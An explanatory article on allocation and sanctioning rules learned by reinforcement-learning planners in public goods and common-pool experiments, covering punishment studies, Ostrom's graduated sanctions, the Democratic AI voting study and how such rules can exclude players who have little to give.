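# Cooperation-enforcing rules learned by AI and the cost of being excluded by them

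## Shared resources, free riding and rules that punish it

A cooperation-enforcing rule keeps members of a group contributing to a shared resource by penalizing those who hold back. Irrigation communities and fishing villages have lived under such rules for centuries. AI systems can now learn them by trial and error in simulated economies, and researchers have tested some of the learned rules on people playing for real money. Under these rules, participants who contribute too little often receive less, pay a fine, or get nothing for a while. Such penalties can sustain a shared fund, but they can also exclude people who contributed little because they didn't have much to give.

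### The public goods game and the common pool

Economists usually study the problem with the public goods game, in which players contribute to a fund that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. The group gains when players contribute, but each player gains by holding back. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses four players and a multiplier of 1.6. Suppose each player starts the round with an endowment of 10 coins to give or keep. If all four give everything, the fund grows from 40 coins to 64 and pays each player 16. If one player keeps its 10 coins, the fund grows from 30 to 48 and pays each player 12, including the one who gave nothing. That player, the free rider, finishes with 22 coins, while the other three finish with 12 each.

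| Players who keep everything | Each giver ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 4 | – | 10 | 40 |

A player with endowment e who gives c ends the round with e − c + mC/N, where C is the group's total giving, m the multiplier and N the number of players. With m = 1.6 and N = 4, each coin given returns 0.4 of a coin to the giver. The giver therefore loses 0.6 of a coin for each one given, whatever the others do, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. This conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever m is between 1 and N. Defection means giving less than the cooperative level or, in other games, taking more.

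With two free riders in the group, the remaining givers finish with 8 coins, less than the 10 they could have had by keeping everything. Real groups tend to move toward free riding. People typically start by giving 40 to 60 percent of their endowment, but in twelve experiments that Fehr and Schmidt surveyed, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing in the last round.

A common-pool resource is a shared stock that regrows but can be used up, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. *Beyond Markets and States*, the Nobel lecture of the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2009), sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people out and how much one person's use reduces what remains. It is hard to keep people from using either a weather forecast or a fishery, but only use of the fishery leaves less for others.

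The larger difference for rule design is that a common pool carries over from one round to the next, whereas in the ordinary public goods game every player gets 10 fresh coins each round, however badly the last one went. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, built a game around a pool of at most 200 units. A central allocator supplies four players from the pool, and whatever they send back grows by 40 percent. If the allocator hands out everything, the players must return about 71 percent of it to keep the pool level. If they return only half, the pool falls from 200 to 140, then to 98, and is below 10 after nine rounds. If they start returning 80 percent when the pool is at 98, they need seven rounds to refill what they lost in two.

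### Sanctions, from mild to severe

A sanction is any loss imposed on a participant for defection. The mildest is a smaller share, which still gives the participant something and can grow if it gives more. A fine takes away coins the participant already has. Exclusion denies it a share of the resource, or the chance to take part, for one or more rounds or permanently. This order from mildest to harshest is approximate, since a fine of ten coins is a bigger loss than missing a round worth five. The categories also overlap. Where shares depend on past giving, a share can shrink to zero, and a participant with nothing to give then keeps receiving nothing.

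FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, which draws on a survey by Margaret McKean, describes escalating penalties of this kind in the codes that governed Japanese villages' common land. Village detectives first confiscated an offender's illegal harvest, equipment and horse. The offender got the equipment and horse back after apologising and paying a fine in sake. If the offence was more serious or the apology was poor, the head of the household or a temple priest had to apologise and offer more. The next penalty was ostracism, and the last was banishment. Villagers ostracised offenders in stages, ending social contact before economic dealings, but they always continued to help with funerals and fires.

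Economists expect sanctions to sustain cooperation because they change the payoffs. The free rider in the worked round gains 6 coins by keeping its 10, so giving becomes the better choice if keeping them always brings a fine of more than 6. If the rule catches only half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 12. At an inspection rate of one in sixteen, it has to exceed 96. Rates that low are realistic. *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom's published Nobel lecture, describes a field experiment in Colombia that used one in sixteen. Villagers under an externally imposed limit, inspected at that rate, took more from a simulated forest than villagers who had no limit and could talk to each other.

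Sanctions also have an indirect effect because many people are conditional cooperators, who give as long as others do. Without sanctions, their only response to a free rider is to stop giving, which hurts the other givers too. A penalty on the free rider alone lets everyone else keep giving.

### Who pays for the punishment

In peer punishment, one participant sanctions another and usually pays to do so. If each coin spent removes three from the target, wiping out the free rider's 6-coin gain costs 2 coins. The giver who pays finishes the round with 10 coins and the other two givers finish with 12, though all three benefit equally if the free rider reforms. Each would therefore rather that another paid. This makes punishment itself a public good on which players can free ride, a problem theorists call the second-order dilemma. Purely selfish players would never pay to punish, and potential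 free riders would know this, so the threat would deter no one.

Fehr and Gächter tested that prediction with 112 students in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000. Students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and the same return of 0.4 per token as in the worked round. They played ten periods with punishment and ten without. In the punishment periods, players saw what each of the others had given and could buy points to punish them. Each point cut the target's earnings for that period by a tenth. One point cost the buyer 1 token, and the price rose to 30 tokens for ten points.

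People paid to punish free riders. In groups that stayed together, average giving in the final period was 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. In groups reshuffled every period, it was 1.9 and 12.3. Two extra sessions, in which no participant met another twice, showed much the same pattern, so people cannot have been punishing only in the hope of profiting later from a reformed free rider. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. In a separate questionnaire, people imagining a free rider among generous givers rated their annoyance at 5.7 on a seven-point scale.

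Punishment lowered earnings at first, so a trial of only three periods would have made the rule look like a failure. In the first period, groups earned roughly 40 percent less than they did without punishment. Groups that stayed together were earning more with punishment by the fourth period, and reshuffled groups by the ninth. Their gains in the final period were about 20 and 10 percent, respectively.

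Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose to live under such a system. Their 84 participants played in groups of twelve for thirty rounds. Before each round, everyone chose between a community without sanctions and one in which members could pay a token to give another member one token or take away three. At first 37 percent chose the sanctioning community. By the last round 93 percent did, and its members gave 19.3 of their 20 tokens, against 3.2 in the other community, and earned more. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. The results in five laboratories met every criterion set in advance. In Oxford only 64 percent of participants ended up in the sanctioning community, and its members were not reliably better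 off in either Oxford or Warsaw. The result is robust, at least in Europe and at that price of punishment. However, participants could leave the community after any round, so the result is weaker support for a rule that people cannot leave.

Peer fines look less effective in common-pool experiments. When Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker let players pay a fee to fine one another, overuse fell, but players fined so often that the cost exceeded the gain. Some fines looked like revenge by people who had been fined. Groups that could talk first and then adopted their own sanctioning system did far better, earning 90 percent of the best possible return after subtracting the fines.

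Outside the laboratory, Ostrom compared resource systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to have graduated sanctions, which start very low and grow stronger if a user keeps breaking the rule. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* also ties the penalty to the seriousness and context of the offence. Ostrom never found a field example of game theory's "grim trigger", a strategy that answers a single defection by withdrawing cooperation for good. One reason may be that people make mistakes and have bad harvests. As FAO points out, a player who can only cooperate or defect cannot issue a warning, and if accidents are frequent enough, harsh retaliation can destroy the cooperation it was meant to protect.

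Field studies support Ostrom's principles as a group. Two-thirds of more than 100 studies found most of the principles present in robust systems and absent from failed ones. But this provides little evidence about graduated sanctions on their own. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) isolated these sanctions in a laboratory game and found that they outperformed strict sanctions in the long term.

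### Where a learned rule can sit

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely. The designer chooses only the reward, so a program can learn to punish without anyone writing a punishment into it. If withholding coins from defectors raises its reward, it may well learn to withhold them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at once, each from its own reward. Each program is part of the others' environment, so the best action for one changes as the others learn. For example, a program that has learned to contribute may stop once its neighbours have learned to benefit from its contributions without making their own.

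A learned rule can be built into a planner, a central system that decides what each participant receives. Koster and colleagues' planner, for example, divided the fund among the players after each round. A planner loses nothing by paying a defector less, so the second-order dilemma disappears. But any mistake in its standard affects every participant at once, and the standard may exist only as a pattern in the allocations.

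Alternatively, the agents can sanction each other without a central authority. Each decides from its own experience whom to fine, block or refuse to share with. Punishing again lowers the punisher's own reward, and the punished agent may take revenge. Any common standard has to be inferred from what the agents do.

Agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also follow rules written in ordinary words. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned the choice between Gürerk's two communities into text instructions for groups of seven such agents. The instructions set the price and effect of a punishment, and the agents decided when to use it. Anyone can read a written rule before it takes effect, which is harder with a rule stored in a neural network. The text still leaves open how the agents will apply the rule, so a designer has to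 check both the text and what the agents do.

### Inability, refusal and inequality

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, punishment depended on how far a player's contribution fell below the average of the others in the group. In stable groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average lost about two-thirds of that period's earnings. Everyone had 20 tokens, so a low contribution was always a choice, but outside the laboratory a participant may be unable to give more. A participant's capacity is the most it can contribute, given its endowment, skill, speed, position and unavoidable needs. It gives either its capacity or the amount it is willing to give, whichever is smaller.

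A rule whose only input is the contribution cannot distinguish a player who is unable to give more from one who refuses to. Suppose two players each give 2 coins, one from an endowment of 2 and the other from an endowment of 10. The rule must treat them alike, however it was designed or trained. Dividing each contribution by the endowment separates these two players, since the poorer gave 100 percent and the richer 20 percent. But a player who has 10 coins, must spend 8 on medicine and gives the remaining 2 would also score 20 percent. Telling inability from refusal takes further information, such as what the player does when it has more to give.

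Human judges have faced the same difficulty. *Let the Punishment Fit the Criminal* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2018) studies trials for stealing irrigation water in Mula, in south-eastern Spain, between 1851 and 1948. Its model distinguishes needy farmers, whose trees would wither without water they could not afford, from greedy ones. The judges could not observe need directly, but they knew the weather and the defendant's standing and record. They could fine up to 25 pesetas, a week's wage, but the average fine was 5. Fines were low for poor farmers and first offenders, and higher for repeat offenders and the wealthy. However, fines rose in dry months, when stolen water was worth most.

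Punishing repeat offenders more harshly makes sense when hardship is temporary. A farmer who steals because of a drought can stop when it ends, while a greedy farmer will continue, so a second theft is better evidence of greed than a first. But a participant whose capacity is permanently low will fall short every round, and its record will look the same as the greedy farmer's. A graduated sanction that counts only repetitions would punish that participant most severely.

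Researchers commonly use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal a rule leaves people. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. It equals the sum of the gaps between every pair of people, divided by the number of people times the total they hold. If four players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, three of the gaps are 8 and three are 0, so the coefficient is 24/(4 × 16) = 0.375. The maximum for a group of four is 0.75, reached when one player has everything, so a value of 0.4 is more extreme there than it would be for a country.

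The coefficient also doesn't measure how much there is to share. In the worked round, it is 0 both when all four players give and finish with 16 coins each and when nobody gives and they finish with 10 each. With one free rider, it is 0.13. Koster and colleagues found the lowest coefficients in games where the pool had collapsed and nobody was receiving anything. The coefficient needs to be read alongside the surplus, which is the total that players take home over all rounds.

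## Choosing what counts as a fair contribution and what the rule should maximise

Before training, the designer of a learned rule must decide how to measure contributions and what to reward the planner for. These decisions largely determine who gets punished. A rule based on the number of coins contributed penalizes different players from one based on the fraction of the endowment contributed. A planner rewarded for the group's total earnings gets no extra reward for dividing them more evenly.

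Democratic AI, an early attempt to learn such a rule, shows the effect of both decisions. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (July 2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a planner to design a rule that players would vote for. They kept the four players and the multiplier of 1.6 but made the endowments unequal. One player received 10 coins every round, and the other three each received the same smaller amount of 2, 4, 6 or 8 coins (10 in one version). The richer player was chosen at random, and endowments never changed, so a bad round did not make a player poorer in the next. The planner could not add or remove money.

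### Three ways to divide the same fund

Koster and colleagues compared their planner with three standard rules, which they named after positions in political philosophy. Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") gives every player the same amount, regardless of what they contributed. Shares by amount given ("libertarian") returns 1.6 coins to each player for every coin that player put in. Shares by fraction given ("liberal egalitarian") divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their starting coins that each player contributed, on the principle that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for their starting position.

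Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2. The rich player gives 4 coins and the three poor players give everything. The contributions add up to 10 coins, so the fund is 16.

| Rule | Payout to rich player | Payout to each poor player | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Shares by amount | 6.4 | 3.2 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
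| Shares by fraction | 1.9 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 0.11 |

The rich player contributes 4 coins, more than anyone else in the group, and receives the largest payout if the rule counts coins. If the rule instead counts the fraction of their endowment that players contribute, the rich player ranks as the least generous and gets back less than half of what it put in.

All three rules belong to a family with two adjustable parameters, v and w. A player's payout y mixes a relative part and an absolute part:

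y = v·y_rel + (1 − v)·y_abs

y_abs = m[w·c + (1 − w)·c̄]

y_rel = m(C/P)[w·ρ + (1 − w)·ρ̄]

Here m is the multiplier, c is the player's contribution and c̄ is the average contribution of the other three. ρ is the player's relative contribution, c divided by the endowment, and ρ̄ is the average relative contribution of the other three. C is the sum of all contributions and P is the sum of all relative contributions. The factor C/P converts relative contributions back into coins and makes the payouts add up to the fund. In the example, P is 0.4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.4, and the rich player receives 1.6 × (10/3.4) × 0.4, or about 1.9.

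The parameter v sets how far the rule measures contributions as fractions of a player's endowment rather than in coins, and w sets how far a player's payout depends on its own contribution. Shares by amount has w = 1 and v = 0, and shares by fraction has both equal to 1. Setting w to 1/4 gives everyone's contribution the same weight, which produces equal shares whatever v is. When all endowments are equal, v makes no difference, so a designer who tests a rule only on equal players cannot tell which measure is better.

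The three rules also give players different reasons to contribute. Under equal shares, each coin returns 0.4 to the giver, so the usual dilemma applies. Under shares by amount, each coin returns 1.6, so everyone does best by giving everything, but each player is in effect investing alone, and the poor get nothing from the rich player's giving. Under shares by fraction, a poor player who gives both coins always gets back at least 3.2, but the rich player loses by giving anything. If the others give everything, the rich player ends with 10 coins by keeping all of its own, 7.9 by giving 4, and 6.4 by giving all 10.

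People behaved much as expected from this arithmetic, even though they had to learn each rule from its payouts. In an experiment with 756 participants, rich players gave less over time under equal shares and more over time under shares by amount. Under shares by fraction, poor players quickly learned to contribute, while the rich player's giving stayed flat and was lower when the other three were poorer. Measuring contributions in a way that favours poor players can therefore reduce the fund they are paid from.

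Shares by amount have their own risk when payouts determine what people can give later. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated agents on a network who belong to several overlapping pools and need a minimum stock to contribute at all. Equal shares drove cooperation almost to zero. Shares by amount kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned planner far outperformed both of these familiar rules, reaching nearly full cooperation with a coefficient of about 0.3. The study did not include shares by fraction as a baseline.

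### Training a planner to win votes

Koster and colleagues let votes decide, so they did not have to pick one of the three rules. Training a planner directly on people would have been too slow and expensive, so they first built virtual players from about 4,000 sets of pilot data. Each was a small neural network that took in the game so far and predicted what a person would contribute next.

The virtual players also voted. In the pilot data, the best predictor of a person's vote was relative payout, which is payout divided by endowment. A virtual player voted for the better-paying of two rules with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.4d)), where d is the difference in that player's relative payouts between the rules, summed over ten rounds. An extra coin moves d by 0.5 for a player with 2 coins but by only 0.1 for a player with 10, so with three poor voters and one rich one, the vote favours rules that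 pay the poor.

In each round of a simulated game, the planner received everyone's endowment, contribution and relative contribution, and returned four shares that added up to one. Its reward was the number of virtual votes it won against the "shares by fraction" rule, which had beaten the other rules in a preliminary tournament. After 10,000 updates, the researchers froze the planner and tested it with people.

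The planner's inputs limited what it could learn. It could pay players by the fraction of their endowment they contributed only because the researchers included endowments in those inputs. It had no memory, which made its rule easier to describe but prevented it from treating a first lapse more gently than a tenth. It therefore could not learn the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lasting institutions.

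The planner learned to pay players roughly in proportion to their relative contributions, but to return almost nothing to a player who gave less than about half of its endowment. Nobody had written that threshold into the rule. Koster and colleagues note that the learned rule gave both rich and poor players a strong incentive to compete in giving, whereas shares by fraction had not done so for the rich. The rich player in the worked round, who gave 40 percent, would fall below the threshold.

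Because the threshold applies to fractions, it doesn't penalize players for having a small endowment, but it does penalize those whose money is already committed, such as the one who needs 8 of its 10 coins for medicine. Every participant in the experiment was free to give the whole endowment, so the votes are not evidence that people would accept the threshold in a group where some members could not reach it.

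### How people voted

In the main test, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under one of the standard rules, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money. The learned rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 percent against shares by amount and 54.5 percent against shares by fraction. Its narrowest win was therefore over the rule it most resembled, and that result varied with the endowments:

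| Endowments | People's votes for the learned rule over shares by fraction | Virtual players' votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

In the two most unequal conditions combined, the learned rule got 47.4 percent of the vote, which is not reliably different from an even split. So the threshold did not detectably make the rule more popular where the poor were poorest. The virtual players' votes missed most of the variation between conditions. They gave the learned rule a narrow win in every condition, including the one where 56 percent of people preferred the plain rule, so anyone relying on the simulated vote alone would have recommended the threshold everywhere.

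When endowments are equal, sharing by fraction and sharing by amount are the same rule. The learned rule beat it in both tests, with 64.5 and 59.9 percent. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by members of the same group, reports that the planner over-rewarded giving in this condition, presumably because that helped people learn sooner that giving paid.

The votes mostly reflected self-interest. In a questionnaire after the vote, people's answers about which rule would make them better off best predicted how they had voted. Their beliefs about which rule was fairer also predicted their votes, but less strongly.

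Koster and colleagues then tested whether people could design a rule as popular as the learned one. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour to act as referees and divide the fund, paid them £2 for every vote they won, and had them compete with the learned rule in groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The learned rule won 62.4 percent of the votes. The referees were less willing to give the rich player a low payout, and they under-rewarded poor players who contributed most of their small endowments. Although the referees could remember earlier rounds and the learned rule had no memory of them, the referees' payouts responded less to what players contributed.

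### The same objective with the wrong players

The rule depended on how the simulated players behaved as well as on the planner's reward. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner with the same objective, but replaced the virtual players that imitated people with ones that pursued their own earnings. These selfish players knew the rule exactly, and each round they adjusted their giving in whichever direction would raise their immediate return. Both kinds of player voted by the same formula, so the two planners differed only in the giving behaviour they were trained on.

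When endowments were unequal, the second planner learned to neglect the richest player and pay the fund mainly to the other three. When real people played under this rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing. The fund shrank and everyone lost, including the poor players, even though favouring three voters out of four looks like a sensible election strategy. Group surplus was lower than under the original planner, which won 57.2 percent of 736 votes. With equal endowments, where there was no rich player to neglect, the two planners performed almost identically.

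Both planners had the same objective, but one produced a harsher rule because it relied on a mistaken model of how people respond when they get little back. The mistake only became clear in a trial with paid participants.

In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed another of the designer's choices, the rival rule that the planner trains against. Groups played twice under the same planner and voted for the game they had liked better. The two games differed only in how people happened to behave, but the votes still carried information about which allocations players preferred. The researchers used the votes to update the simulated players, trained the planner against a copy of itself, and repeated the cycle seven times with 1,656 people in all. New participants preferred the final rule to a strong baseline. During training, the rule distinguished more and more sharply between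 behaviour it rewarded and behaviour it punished. So the harsh treatment of low contributors does not seem to be a by-product of training against shares by fraction.

### When players differ in what they have and what they can do

In these games, a coin is worth the same to the fund no matter who gives it. Outside them, one person's hour or coin may achieve more than another's, so the designer has to decide whether to measure a fair contribution by effort or by result. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) worked out when cooperation can last in groups whose members differ in this way, if the only threat is to stop giving.

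In their model each player i has an endowment e_i and a productivity r_i, the number by which the game multiplies that player's contributions. The fund is shared equally among n players, and after each round there is another with probability δ. Everyone can go on giving everything only if, for each player with an endowment,

(δ/n) × (sum of r_j·e_j over the other players) ≥ (1 − r_i/n) × e_i

The left side of the condition is what player i expects to lose in future if the others stop giving, and the right side is what it saves by keeping its endowment now. The condition comes from the grim trigger, a strategy in which one defection ends cooperation for good. No threat available in this game is harsher, so if the grim trigger cannot sustain full cooperation, no other strategy can.

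Under equal shares, the rich player in Koster and colleagues' game fails this test badly. It gains 6 coins a round by keeping its 10 instead of contributing them. If the other three players have 2 coins each, their contributions give the rich player only 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 coins a round, so the threat of losing them would not deter it even if the game were certain to continue. The others would need at least 5 coins each to deter it. The game had a known last round, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but it shows why poor players who can only withhold their own contributions have so little influence over a rich one.

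Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation is impossible whenever one player holds too much of the total endowment. Equal endowments support cooperation best if everyone is equally productive, but moderate inequality can work better if productivity differs. The least productive player gets the least back from what it contributes, so it is the most tempted to keep its endowment. Giving that player a smaller endowment leaves it less to withhold and more to lose if the others stop contributing.

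Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, distinguish two things a designer might want from the endowments. The most resilient division sustains full cooperation at the lowest possible δ. The most efficient one gives the highest group total that full cooperation can sustain at a given δ. Applying the two papers' formulas to a pair with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 shows how far apart these can be:

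| More productive player's share of the endowment | Group total per coin if both give everything | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.45 | impossible to sustain |
| 50% | 1.60 | 37% |
| 69% (most resilient) | 1.71 | 17% |
| 75% | 1.75 | 23% |
| 92% (most efficient if δ is 0.9) | 1.85 | 90% |

Moving from the most resilient division to the most efficient one raises the total by 8 percent and uses up all the safety margin. Hübner and colleagues prove that the most efficient division is also more unequal than the most resilient one, except in special cases such as equal productivities. It can leave the least productive player with no endowment, which the most resilient division never does. In simulations with three players with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, group earnings were highest when the least productive player had no endowment. That player still collected a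 third of the fund because the model shares it equally, but would have received nothing under a rule that pays by contribution.

These results favour unequal endowments mainly in small groups. As a group grows and productivities stay the same, the most resilient division approaches equality. With ten players and a highest productivity of 1.9, the largest endowment in that division is at most 11 percent bigger than the smallest.

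Hauser and colleagues tested the two-player predictions with 436 people recruited online. Pairs played at least 20 rounds with equal or unequal endowments and equal or unequal productivities. They earned the largest surplus when the more productive player had 75 tokens and the other had 25. The poorer player in these pairs still earned about as much as players in pairs with the same productivities but equal endowments. When the less productive player had the 75 tokens, contributions were far lower, as the first row of the table suggests.

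The participants' own idea of a fair contribution also changed between these arrangements. When the richer player was more productive, they usually matched the share of tokens the other player gave, contributing all 75 of their tokens if the other gave all 25. When the richer player was less productive, they often matched only the number of tokens. In 12.4 percent of those rounds, both players gave 25 tokens, which was all the poorer player had but only a third of what the richer player had. A planner trained to imitate people may therefore learn whichever measure of fairness suited the richer players in its data.

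A designer needs to know who is productive, but Hauser and colleagues warn that productivity may be known only imperfectly. A rule that mistakenly gives more to less productive people creates the arrangement in which cooperation broke down.

### What each objective rewards and ignores

Suppose again that the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2, and that the three poor players give everything. The outcome then depends on the rule and on the rich player:

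| Rule and rich player's contribution | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by amount, gives 10 | 16 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| Shares by fraction, gives 10 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 25.6 |
| Shares by fraction, gives 4 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 22 |
| Shares by fraction, gives nothing | 10 | 3.2 | 19.6 |

A planner rewarded for total surplus, like the one Koster, Pîslar and colleagues later trained for their common pool, would score the top two rows equally, although the poor players earn twice as much in one as in the other. Such a planner would tend to find shares by amount, because the rich player willingly gives 10 coins only under that rule. Excluding a participant lowers the planner's score only by what that participant would have added to the total, which is very little for someone with little to give.

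One remedy is to put equality into the reward. The AI Economist, a planner that set taxes in a simulated economy, maximised productivity multiplied by a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient, so the reward was zero if either was zero. But a single measure of equality does not capture who pays for it. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the planner set marginal tax rates above 50 percent at every income level, and that the highest rates, up to 80 percent, fell on lower incomes.

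A planner that maximises votes favours whatever suits the majority. In the table, three of the four players prefer any outcome that pays the poor more than 3.2 coins, so the planner can gain votes by choosing one. This protects the poor only when they are the majority. If three players had 10 coins and one had 2, and everyone gave everything, shares by fraction would leave each player with 12.8. Shares by amount would leave the three rich players with 16 each and the poor one with 3.2, so they would win the vote three to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a "tyranny of the majority", which was less acute in their game because the disadvantaged always outnumbered the advantaged.

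Votes also barely reflect how much the losers lose. Under the virtual players' formula, a player whose relative payouts fall by 3 over ten rounds has only a 1.5 percent chance of voting for the rule. The planner can then take away the rest of that player's payout and lose almost no more votes. It has a reason to stop only if the player's contributions are still worth having, which again gives weak protection to someone with little to contribute.

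Maximising the payoff of whoever ends up worst off is the most direct way to take such a player into account. This objective ranks the second row of the table first, at 6.4 coins, and the third row next, at 4.7. It also discourages driving the rich player away, since the poor players' payoff drops to 3.2 when the rich player gives nothing. Oin and colleagues mention this approach, known as max–min, among the ways reinforcement learning researchers already build fairness into training.

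Max–min depends only on the lowest payout, so it scores the first and last rows of the table equally even though their totals differ by 6 coins. It also gives the worst-off player the same protection whether that player refuses to give or cannot. If one participant ends with nothing under every rule the planner tries, the score stays at zero and gives training no basis for favouring one rule over another. A designer could avoid some of these problems by keeping votes or surplus as the main reward and requiring a minimum payout for everyone. Koster and colleagues suggest a combination of this kind, with constraints that protect particular groups, but they did not train a planner with one.

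## How a learned allocation rule comes to exclude people

In a common pool, a player can give only what it has just received, unlike in the voting experiment. A low payout therefore limits how much the player can give, and a rule that rewards past giving then lowers the next payout too. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner for such a pool in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. The planner learned to exclude players often but briefly, although its reward had no term for exclusion or equality.

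### The pool and the rules for dividing it

The pool starts full, at 200 units. Each round the planner makes an offer to each of the four players, and once they have returned as much as they like, the pool becomes

R_next = min(200, R − E + (1 + r)C)

where R is the current pool, E the total offered, C the total returned and r the growth factor, 0.4. The preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), gives r as 1.4. Anyone who puts that value into the equation will multiply returns by 2.4 instead of 1.4.

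Koster and colleagues compared their planner with three hand-written rules from a single family. These rules hand out the whole pool every round, equally in the first round and afterwards by the formula

e_i = w·R/4 + (1 − w)·R·c_i/C

Here e_i is the offer to player i, and c_i is the amount that player returned in the previous round. The weight w is different from the w in the voting experiment. At w = 1 everyone gets an equal share, at w = 0 each player's share is proportional to c_i, and at w = 0.5 the rule mixes the two equally.

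Suppose the pool is full and each player is offered 50 units. Three players return 36 and the fourth returns nothing. The total returned is 108, which grows to 151.2, and the rules divide that very differently:

| Rule | Next offer to the defector | Next offer to each of the others | Fraction the others must return to keep the pool level if the fourth player never returns anything |
|---|---|---|---|
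| Proportional (w = 0) | 0 | 50.4 | 71% |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 18.9 | 44.1 | 82% |
| Equal (w = 1) | 37.8 | 37.8 | 95% |

As the last column shows, whatever the rule keeps giving a persistent free rider must come out of what the other three could have kept.

### How one zero becomes permanent

Under the proportional rule, the defector's share of the next pool is 0/108, so its offer is 0. A player offered 0 can only return 0, so its next share is also 0. The formula uses only the last return, so the player cannot change this result, and a single decision to return nothing can create a poverty trap.

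The first zero has the same effect whether the player was greedy, curious about what would happen, or slow. The first time a player ran out of time, the software recorded whatever the slider showed, so leaving it at zero would have had that effect too. The loss is also out of proportion to the offence. A player who keeps 14 units a round for 40 rounds collects 560, whereas one who keeps all 50 in the first round leaves with 50.

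Players can fall into the trap without choosing to return zero. While the pool is below its maximum, it equals 1.4C, and the proportional formula reduces to e_i = 1.4c_i. Each player's next offer is then 40 percent more than what that player just returned, and depends on nothing else. Someone who returns half of every offer is therefore offered 30 percent less each round, going from 50 to 35 to 24.5, and falls below 1 unit after about 11 rounds. Players could return only whole units, so anyone offered less than 1 had to return 0 and was offered nothing from then on.

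When the pool is full, players also compete for shares of a fixed total. Suppose three of them return 80 percent of their offers and the fourth returns 71.4 percent, the fraction that keeps the pool level. The fourth player's next offer falls from 50 to about 46, and by the end of a 40-round game it has fallen to about 1. A proportional rule can exclude someone who gives as much as the pool needs, just because the others give more.

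This process harms the players but is fairly good for the pool. If only one player is left, it gets back everything it returns plus 40 percent growth, up to the maximum, and nobody can free ride on it. Koster and colleagues quote a maxim from resource economics that "the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend".

### How equal sharing ends with nobody receiving anything

Equal sharing has the opposite fault, because it makes everyone the same next offer whatever they did. In the example, the defector keeps 50 units and the others keep 14 each, yet all four then receive 37.8. While the pool is below its maximum, each unit returned to it becomes 1.4 units, but only 0.35 of that goes to the player who returned it.

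If one player never returns anything, the other three must return 95 percent of what they are offered to keep the pool full. Each of them would keep 2.4 units a round while the free rider kept 50. With two free riders, the other two players can't keep the pool full, because they receive 100 units between them and the pool needs about 143 back. Even if they return everything, the pool shrinks by 30 percent a round. Once it falls below 4 units, each offer is below 1, so nobody can return a whole unit. The pool then goes to zero for good, which excludes all four players even though the rule never singled anyone out.

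The mixed rule always leaves a defector some coins to return, so returning nothing once never excludes a player permanently. Its weakness is that the incentive to return coins can be too small. Below the maximum, each extra coin returned raises the player's own next offer by 0.35w + 1.4(1 − w) coins, which is 0.875 when w is 0.5. This increase exceeds one coin only if w is below about 0.38.

### Training a planner on total surplus

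These rules respond to the size of the pool only by scaling every offer up or down. Koster and colleagues wanted a planner that could respond in other ways, and they trained it on virtual players, as they had in the voting experiment.

The researchers began with 537 games between real people. Hand-written rules made the offers in 303 games, and a prototype planner made them in the other 234. The virtual players trained on these records took the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the pool as input. They had memory, so earlier rounds could affect their predictions. The researchers kept four of these virtual players, choosing ones that produced a high surplus under the hand-written rules and a low surplus when offers were random.

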